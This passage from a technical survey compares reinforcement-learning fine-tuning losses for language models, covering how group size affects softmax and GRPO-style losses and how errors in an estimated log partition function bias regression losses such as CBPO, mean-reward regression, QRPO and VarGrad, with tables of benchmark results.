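The most thorough sweep uses a toy task. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers to output an exact sequence of eight binary symbols, rewarding only perfect answers. The loss is a cross-entropy over K responses. Its target multiplies each response's old probability by the exponential of its standardised reward (the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation). The table gives the final error over 30 seeds. The second and third columns follow from the set-up, because a random guess is right once in 256 tries and standardised rewards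 fix the target's odds.

| K | Groups with a success at the start | Target's boost to a lone success, relative to failures | Error, Kaddour's loss | Error, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.6% | 10 times | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 21 times | 5.2% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 6.1% | 62 times | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| 32 | 11.8% | 310 times | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| 64 | 22.2% | 3,200 times | 0.36% | 5.6% |

Larger groups clearly helped, but Kaddour points out that increasing the group size K both makes a group more likely to contain a success and, because the rewards are standardised, makes the target sharper when a success is rare. In InfoNCA's terms, α falls from 0.43 to 0.12 as K grows from 4 to 64. The largest groups also use 16 times as many responses per prompt as the smallest. Kaddour's language-model runs all used K = 16, so they don't test the effect of group size.

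In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) used the softmax of the rewards to weight updates to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With eight responses per prompt, the model solved 75.8% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 73.5% after GRPO with the same rewards.

That comparison keeps K fixed, but their analysis reveals an effect of K that has nothing to do with estimating Z(x). With 0/1 rewards and α near zero, their average update increases a prompt's success probability p with weight

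( 1 − (1 − p)^(K−1) ) / p

Doubling K from four to eight raises this weight from 1.75 to 1.98 for a prompt that the model solves half the time, and from 2.97 to 6.79 for one that it solves once in a hundred tries. A larger group therefore shifts training towards hard prompts.

Smaller groups can perform better when the total number of responses is fixed. *GlyphBench* (2026) trained language models to play the game Snake, comparing groups of 32 and 512 attempts with a total of 25,600 attempts for each group size. Groups of 32 achieved a higher final return at all three difficulty levels, including 0.824 against 0.585 at the easiest level. However, the number of policy updates also differed, because 25,600 attempts make 800 groups of 32 but only 50 groups of 512. Both group sizes used the same learning rate, which may not suit them equally.

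*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) varied GRPO's group size, the number of responses sampled per prompt, from 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. For a given number of distinct prompts, groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss. For a given amount of computation, smaller groups did better at low budgets and larger groups at high budgets. GRPO does not use a softmax over the group, so these results show the value of sampling more responses but not of applying a softmax to more of them.

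### Use in training libraries

The K-response losses take only about ten lines of PyTorch code, which Chen and colleagues print in their appendix. The developer Wing Lian added NCA to TRL, a widely used open-source training library. In 2025, TRL's DPO trainer offered NCA and EXO, but only in their two-response forms. To use more than two responses, a developer had to write the loss and keep all the responses to a prompt together in the training data.

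NVIDIA trained its released model Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with a two-response version of the loss. According to Sun and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, this version used target rewards from a reward model and the KL direction of InfoNCA. NVIDIA used RLOO for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, but Sun and colleagues recommend the softmax loss for online training, based on their own comparison with RLOO.

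## What happens when an estimated partition function is put into a regression loss?

InfoNCA, EXO and BRAIn compare responses to the same prompt. A regression loss gives each response a target of its own. It starts from the identity log(π*/μ) = r/α − log Z(x), puts the policy in the place of π*, and squares the difference between the two sides:

L = [ log( π_θ(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/α + log Ẑ(x) ]²

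Here Ẑ(x) is an estimate of the partition function. If the estimate were exact, this loss would be zero at π* for every response, whatever its source. Cheng and colleagues use the loss in CBPO for that reason. The target depends on the reward, the reference model and the prompt, but not on the model that wrote the response. CBPO can therefore train on a stronger model's solutions, samples from the reference model and all of the policy's earlier attempts in one pool, without importance weights. Once Ẑ is available, it can also train on one response at a time.

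The estimate is the weak point, because the loss needs log Z and not Z.

### The logarithm of an average is too low

The average of exp(r/α) over K reference responses is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm is a biased estimate of log Z because the logarithm is concave. Underestimating Z by some amount lowers the logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

To find the size of the bias, write Ẑ = Z + e, where the error e averages zero and has variance Var(exp(r/α))/K. Expanding the logarithm around Z gives

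log Ẑ ≈ log Z + e/Z − e²/(2Z²)

The middle term averages zero, so on average log Ẑ falls short of log Z by about

Var( exp(r/α) ) / ( 2 K Z² )

In the running example, Z is 1.8, so the true log Z is 0.588. The variance is 5.76, which makes the shortfall about 0.89/K. The table compares this approximation with exact values.

| K | Average of log Ẑ | Shortfall | Approximation | Upper bound of Cheng and colleagues |
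| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.312 | 0.276 | 0.444 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.483 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.551 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.12 |

The bound in the last column is Var(exp(r/α))/(2Ka²), where a is a lower bound on exp(r/α). CBPO's rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one in a readable format and 0 for anything else, so a is 1. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K, as the bias does, but it is too loose to be useful at small α. If α is 0.1 instead of 0.455 and K is 24, the bound is about 900,000, while the actual shortfall is 0.67.

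The approximation also fails there, this time by underestimating the shortfall at 0.19. Most of the actual shortfall comes from the 8% of samples that contain no correct answer. For those, log Ẑ is 0 instead of 7.7, an error much too large for an expansion around Z to capture.

### From a wrong offset to a wrong policy

An estimate of log Z that is too low raises the targets of all responses by the same amount. At K = 4 in the running example, the average targets are 1.79 for a correct answer and −0.41 for a wrong one, instead of 1.61 and −0.59. The gap between them is still correct at 2.20. But meeting both targets would require probabilities that sum to 1.20, which no policy can have, so training can only reach a compromise.

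The squared loss decides how the policy gives up the excess. Suppose that training uses unlimited responses from μ, with a fresh estimate from K other responses each time. Minimising the average loss under the condition that probabilities sum to one gives

log( π(y)/μ(y) ) = target(y) − c × π(y)/μ(y)

with a positive constant c. The policy falls furthest below the target on the responses whose probability should grow most. In the example, the chance of a correct answer at the optimum is 39.6% for K = 2, 42.9% for K = 4, 45.8% for K = 8 and 48.5% for K = 24, instead of 50%.

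Using a response to estimate its own Ẑ makes the problem worse, because a correct answer raises the estimate and so lowers its own target. With groups of four, the average target for a correct answer falls to 0.95, and the optimum falls from 42.9% to 31%. Cheng and colleagues note this dependence and say that leaving the response out of its own estimate removes it.

These figures assume that training covers every possible response. With only a few dozen responses per prompt, a flexible model can meet all the targets by taking probability from unsampled responses, as with NCA. The probabilities of the sampled responses then keep the right ratios to each other but all end up too high.

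### CBPO's 24 reference responses

Cheng and colleagues draw 24 reference responses per prompt, compute Ẑ once and keep it fixed throughout training, so the error for each prompt never averages out. Of the prompts that the reference model solves one time in ten, 8% have a Ẑ computed entirely from failed responses.

They varied the number while keeping the training data and the number of updates fixed. They used Qwen3-1.7B and tested it with 32 attempts per problem on four mathematics benchmarks.

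| Reference responses used for Ẑ | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 42.36% | 66.52% |
| 16 | 44.15% | 69.09% |
| 24 | 44.56% | 68.72% |
| 32 | 45.27% | 70.15% |

The rows differ only in the quality of Ẑ, which makes them the most direct evidence that errors in the estimate hurt a regression loss. Each accuracy comes from a single training run, but average accuracy varied by only about 0.02 points across the five seeds in the main experiments, so the rise of 2.9 points is unlikely to be noise.

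More reference responses leave less computation for responses from the improving policy. With a total of 40 responses per prompt, 24 reference responses and 16 policy responses gave 44.56%, while 32 and 8 gave 42.26%, and 8 and 32 gave 37.23%. These runs also differ in when training starts and how many updates it makes between rounds of sampling, so 24 may not be the best number in other set-ups.

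The full CBPO method scored 44.57% over five seeds, compared with 42.24% for the usual approach of imitating good solutions and then applying DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Little of that lead comes from the loss itself. When CBPO used the same correct demonstrations and the same number of new responses as the baseline, and discarded each batch after use, it scored 42.37%. The rest of the lead came from wrong demonstrations, reference responses and old attempts, which the regression loss can use but the baseline did not.

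### Using the mean reward instead

Policy mirror descent solves the KL-regularised problem in rounds. Each round uses the current policy π_t in place of μ, samples responses from π_t, and moves the model towards the resulting target policy. The updated policy then starts the next round. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of moving towards the target by regression. One puts an estimated log Z into the regression target. The other uses the mean reward divided by α instead, a method the paper attributes to the technical reports on the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2.

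Averaging the identity r/α = log(π*/π_t) + log Z over responses from π_t shows how the two are related:

log Z = (mean reward)/α + KL(π_t‖π*)

The Kimi version drops the last term. Dropping it does little harm when α is large, because π* is then close to π_t. When α is small, the term can make up most of log Z. For example, if the policy is right one time in ten and α = 0.1, log Z is 7.7, and the mean reward accounts for only 1 of that.

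So the mean reward approximates log Z worse than nearly any estimate from samples, but it varies much less. Suppose the policy generates eight responses to that prompt, and each response's target uses the other seven. The table shows the targets under both versions.

| Correct among the other seven | Probability | Estimated log Z: correct | Estimated log Z: wrong | Mean reward: correct | Mean reward: wrong |
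| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.48 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.9 | −8.1 | 8.6 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.3 | −8.7 | 7.1 | −2.9 |
| Unlimited samples | | 2.3 | −7.7 | 9 | −1 |

With probability 0.48, the other seven responses all fail. A correct answer's target is then 10, compared with 2.3 with unlimited samples, which corresponds to raising its probability by a factor of 22,000 instead of 10. The mean-reward target is also 10 in that case, but it would be 9 with unlimited samples, so its error is 1 rather than 7.7. Across all outcomes, the standard deviation of the offset is 4.1 for the estimated log Z and 1.1 for the mean reward.

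The wrong answers matter more for stability because there are more of them. In a group of eight with one correct answer, both versions give the correct one a target of 10. The estimated log Z gives each of the other seven a target of −8.1, so the eight targets add up to −46. The mean reward gives each of the seven −1.4, so the total is zero. At the start of a round, each target also determines how strongly the update pushes that response's log-probability up or down. With unlimited samples, adding a constant to every target has no effect on the first step, because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero. With only eight samples, a large negative constant strongly lowers the log-probability of whichever responses the model happened to produce.

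Xu and colleagues' error analysis supports the same conclusion. For 0/1 rewards, estimating log Z takes clearly more than 1/p responses per prompt, where p is the success rate. The version with log Z has the lower error only above that number, and below it the estimate's error can be very large.

### The hidden χ² penalty

The mean-reward targets are so high that no policy can meet them. In the case above, with unlimited samples, they would need a total probability of about 811. As with the smaller errors earlier, the policy has to fall short by an amount proportional to π/π_t. Xu and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is the exact solution of a different problem. It maximises

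E_π[r] − α KL(π‖π_t) − (λ/(2α)) χ²(π‖π_t)

where χ²(π‖π_t) is the average of (π/π_t − 1)² over responses from π_t. This penalty grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it mainly restrains large increases. The number λ isn't a setting that a developer chooses. It takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one, and so it depends on the prompt's rewards. For 0/1 rewards and small α, λ/α is close to p(1 − p), which means the χ² penalty remains even as the KL penalty vanishes.

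With α = 0.1 and a success rate of 10%, the solution with the true log Z would raise the rate to 99.96% in a single round, while the mean-reward solution raises it to 75%. Starting from 1%, the resulting rates are 99.6% and 26%. Slower progress on hard prompts is a reasonable precaution, because a success rate of 1% can't be measured from eight or sixteen samples.

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and 16 updates on each large batch of responses. The table shows average scores on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems. For the mean-reward loss, it shows the score for the best of three values of α on the smaller model and the best of two on the larger.

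| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO (GRPO with probability ratios for whole responses) | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient with fresh responses for every update | 18.5 | not tested |
| Mean-reward regression | 19.6 | 44.0 |

On the smaller model, the three values of α, from smallest to largest, gave 19.6, 17.6 and 19.6. This pattern has no obvious cause, so gaps of about two points may be due to chance. The clearer gain over the policy gradient is speed, since reusing each batch for 16 updates made training about 4.5 times as fast per token.

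None of the methods in the table uses an estimated log Z, but Xu and colleagues also trained the 7B model with one. They report that training was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger α. They also recorded how far each method lowered the probability of the responses it suppressed most. The reductions were smaller with the mean reward, as expected from the targets above. This supports their account of the instability, although it comes from one model and one group size.

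A*-PO, a related method that Cheng and colleagues describe, falls between the two. It estimates log Z at a temperature of 0.5 and then runs the regression at 0.001. For a prompt with a 10% success rate, this gives an offset of 0.25 in units of reward, compared with 0.1 for the mean reward and almost 1 for the true value at the lower temperature.

### Changing the reward so that Z is known

The quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues, whose method is called QRPO, avoid the estimate. A response's quantile is the fraction of reference responses that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of reference responses spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. Z is then an integral with a known value:

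Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/α) dt = α ( exp(1/α) − 1 )

At α = 0.1, log Z is 7.70 for every prompt, and the best response has a target of 2.30.

The quantile still has to be estimated from samples. With three reference responses, the estimated quantile of a middling response has a standard deviation of 0.29, or 2.9 after division by α. This error is not small, but it averages to zero and does not move the optimum, because the quantile enters the target linearly, without a logarithm. The noise means that training needs more data, whereas no number of prompts or training steps removes the bias in log Ẑ.

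Part of the improvement comes from a target policy that stays closer to μ. For normally distributed rewards at α = 0.1, the target's KL divergence from μ is 50 with raw rewards but 1.3 with quantiles, because quantiles prevent any response from becoming more than about ten times as probable as it is under μ. Matrenok and colleagues describe the new target as close to best-of-N sampling with N = 1/α + 1.

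The method also relies on continuous rewards. In the running example, a wrong answer scores at least as high as 90% of reference responses and a correct answer at least as high as all of them, so their quantile rewards are 0.9 and 1, and Z again depends on the success rate. Matrenok and colleagues derive a version for rewards that aren't continuous, but it must estimate the averages directly.

They compared QRPO with three other losses, choosing the best of many settings for each. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards, so the partition function Z cancels. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

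| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. A regression with separate targets can evidently compete with pairwise losses when its Z is exact. However, the gap between QRPO and REBEL can't be attributed to the handling of Z alone, because REBEL used the original rewards.

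QRPO needed few reference responses for these results, one per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. Adding more hardly helped when the training responses came from a stronger model, because nearly all of those already scored above the reference responses. When the training responses came from the reference model, performance rose steadily with the number of reference responses.

### Better estimates of a logarithm

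In the running example, no formula based on K responses can estimate log Z without bias at every success rate p. With 0/1 rewards, such an estimate has K + 1 possible values, one for each possible count of correct answers, so its average is a polynomial in p of degree at most K. But log Z is log(1 + 8p), which is not a polynomial.

Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) study a closely related problem in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*. Their rewards contain the logarithm of an answer's frequency, which the training algorithm estimates from a group of K sampled responses, with K about 16. If the true frequency is q, the logarithm of the observed frequency is too low by roughly (1 − q)/(2Kq). This follows from the same expansion as before, and log Z has the same bias for 0/1 rewards at small α, with p in place of q. The bias is largest for the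 rarest answers, so it discourages the model from exploring.

The paper proposes two remedies. The first keeps the logarithm but reads the estimate from a precomputed table designed to minimise the worst-case bias. The bias then shrinks like 1/K² instead of 1/K, which is provably the best rate any estimator can achieve. The second replaces the KL divergence with a penalty for which the reward is a polynomial, since K samples are enough to estimate a polynomial of degree K or less without bias. Like QRPO, this remedy removes the bias by changing the target policy. The results are theoretical and concern answer frequencies, so applying the table to log Z would require a new calculation for the chosen α.

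### Letting the policy supply the offset

The last group of methods treats log Z as an unknown to fit alongside the policy. A second, small network takes the prompt and outputs log Z_φ(x), and training lowers the same squared loss with respect to both networks. Kim and colleagues showed what such a network learns. For a given policy, the loss is lowest when

log Z_φ(x) = (mean reward)/α + KL(μ‖π_θ)

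for responses drawn from μ. This is the earlier identity with the trained policy in the place of π*. Before training, the KL term is zero and the best offset is the Kimi offset, the mean reward over α. As the policy improves, the offset rises with it. In the running example, it goes from 0.22 to the correct value of 0.59 at π*. The mean-reward method never makes this correction within a round, which is why it stops at a different policy.

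The network adds little computation. For a 7-billion-parameter model, computing log Z_φ for a dataset of 40,000 prompts took 0.11 seconds, in training steps that lasted about six minutes. But the network's estimate can lag behind the policy. With one response per prompt, the network could also, in principle, absorb any error in the policy by outputting whatever offset brings the loss to zero, and only the similarity between prompts prevents this.

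With several responses per prompt, the network is unnecessary. Let d_i = log(π_θ/μ) − r_i/α be the residual of response i before adding log Z. The best offset for the group is minus the average residual, so the loss becomes the spread of the residuals around their own mean:

Σ_i ( d_i − d̄ )² = (1/K) Σ_{i<j} ( d_i − d_j )²

The right-hand side contains only differences between pairs of responses, so log Z(x) cancels, as it did for two responses in the first section. At K = 2, this is the REBEL loss up to a constant factor. The loss is zero for every group only when all residuals for a prompt are equal, which means π_θ = π*. It therefore has the correct optimum for any K ≥ 2. The quantity it uses looks like an estimate of log Z but includes the policy's own log-ratios.

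Kim and colleagues tested VarGrad, the group version, against FlowRL, which learns the normaliser. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five mathematics benchmarks, VarGrad learned faster and reached higher accuracy. Their method, PACED-RL, did better than both, and they conclude that learning the normaliser is more effective than estimating it from the group. The comparison doesn't establish that, because PACED-RL also chooses prompts of medium difficulty and replays old successes. Without the replay, its average accuracy fell from 32.1% to 30.2%.

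A drawback of squared losses is that their gradients with respect to the log-ratios grow in proportion to the distance from the target, while InfoNCA's are bounded. At α = 0.01, two responses whose rewards differ by one point have to reach log-ratios that differ by 100, and the loss keeps pushing them towards that gap long after widening it has stopped mattering for what the model writes.

### Four samples against 128

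One experiment appears to contradict the CBPO ablation. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify. Their target, the small-α limit of π*, keeps the reference model's correct proofs in their original proportions and removes everything else. Its normalising constant is the reference model's success rate. They estimated this rate either from the four responses already generated at each training step or in advance from 128 reference responses. The precomputed value brought no clear advantage.

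The difference probably arises because they use a policy gradient rather than a regression loss. Each correct proof has a weight that contains a power of π*/π_θ, and the normalising constant scales the weights of all correct proofs for a problem equally. An error in the constant therefore changes the size of that problem's update but not its direction, except where very large weights are capped. If all four responses fail, the estimate is useless, but there is no update for it to distort. The result suggests that four samples are enough when Z sets the size of a step. In CBPO, log Z is part of the target, and increasing the number of samples from 8 to 32 did help.

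In the regression loss, log Ẑ appears only in the target, so its sampling error shifts the optimum. The policy's term has no matching error to cancel it, because the policy's probabilities sum to one over all responses rather than over the sample. InfoNCA keeps its optimum even when the estimate is poor, because the sampling errors in its soft labels and predictions cancel at π*.
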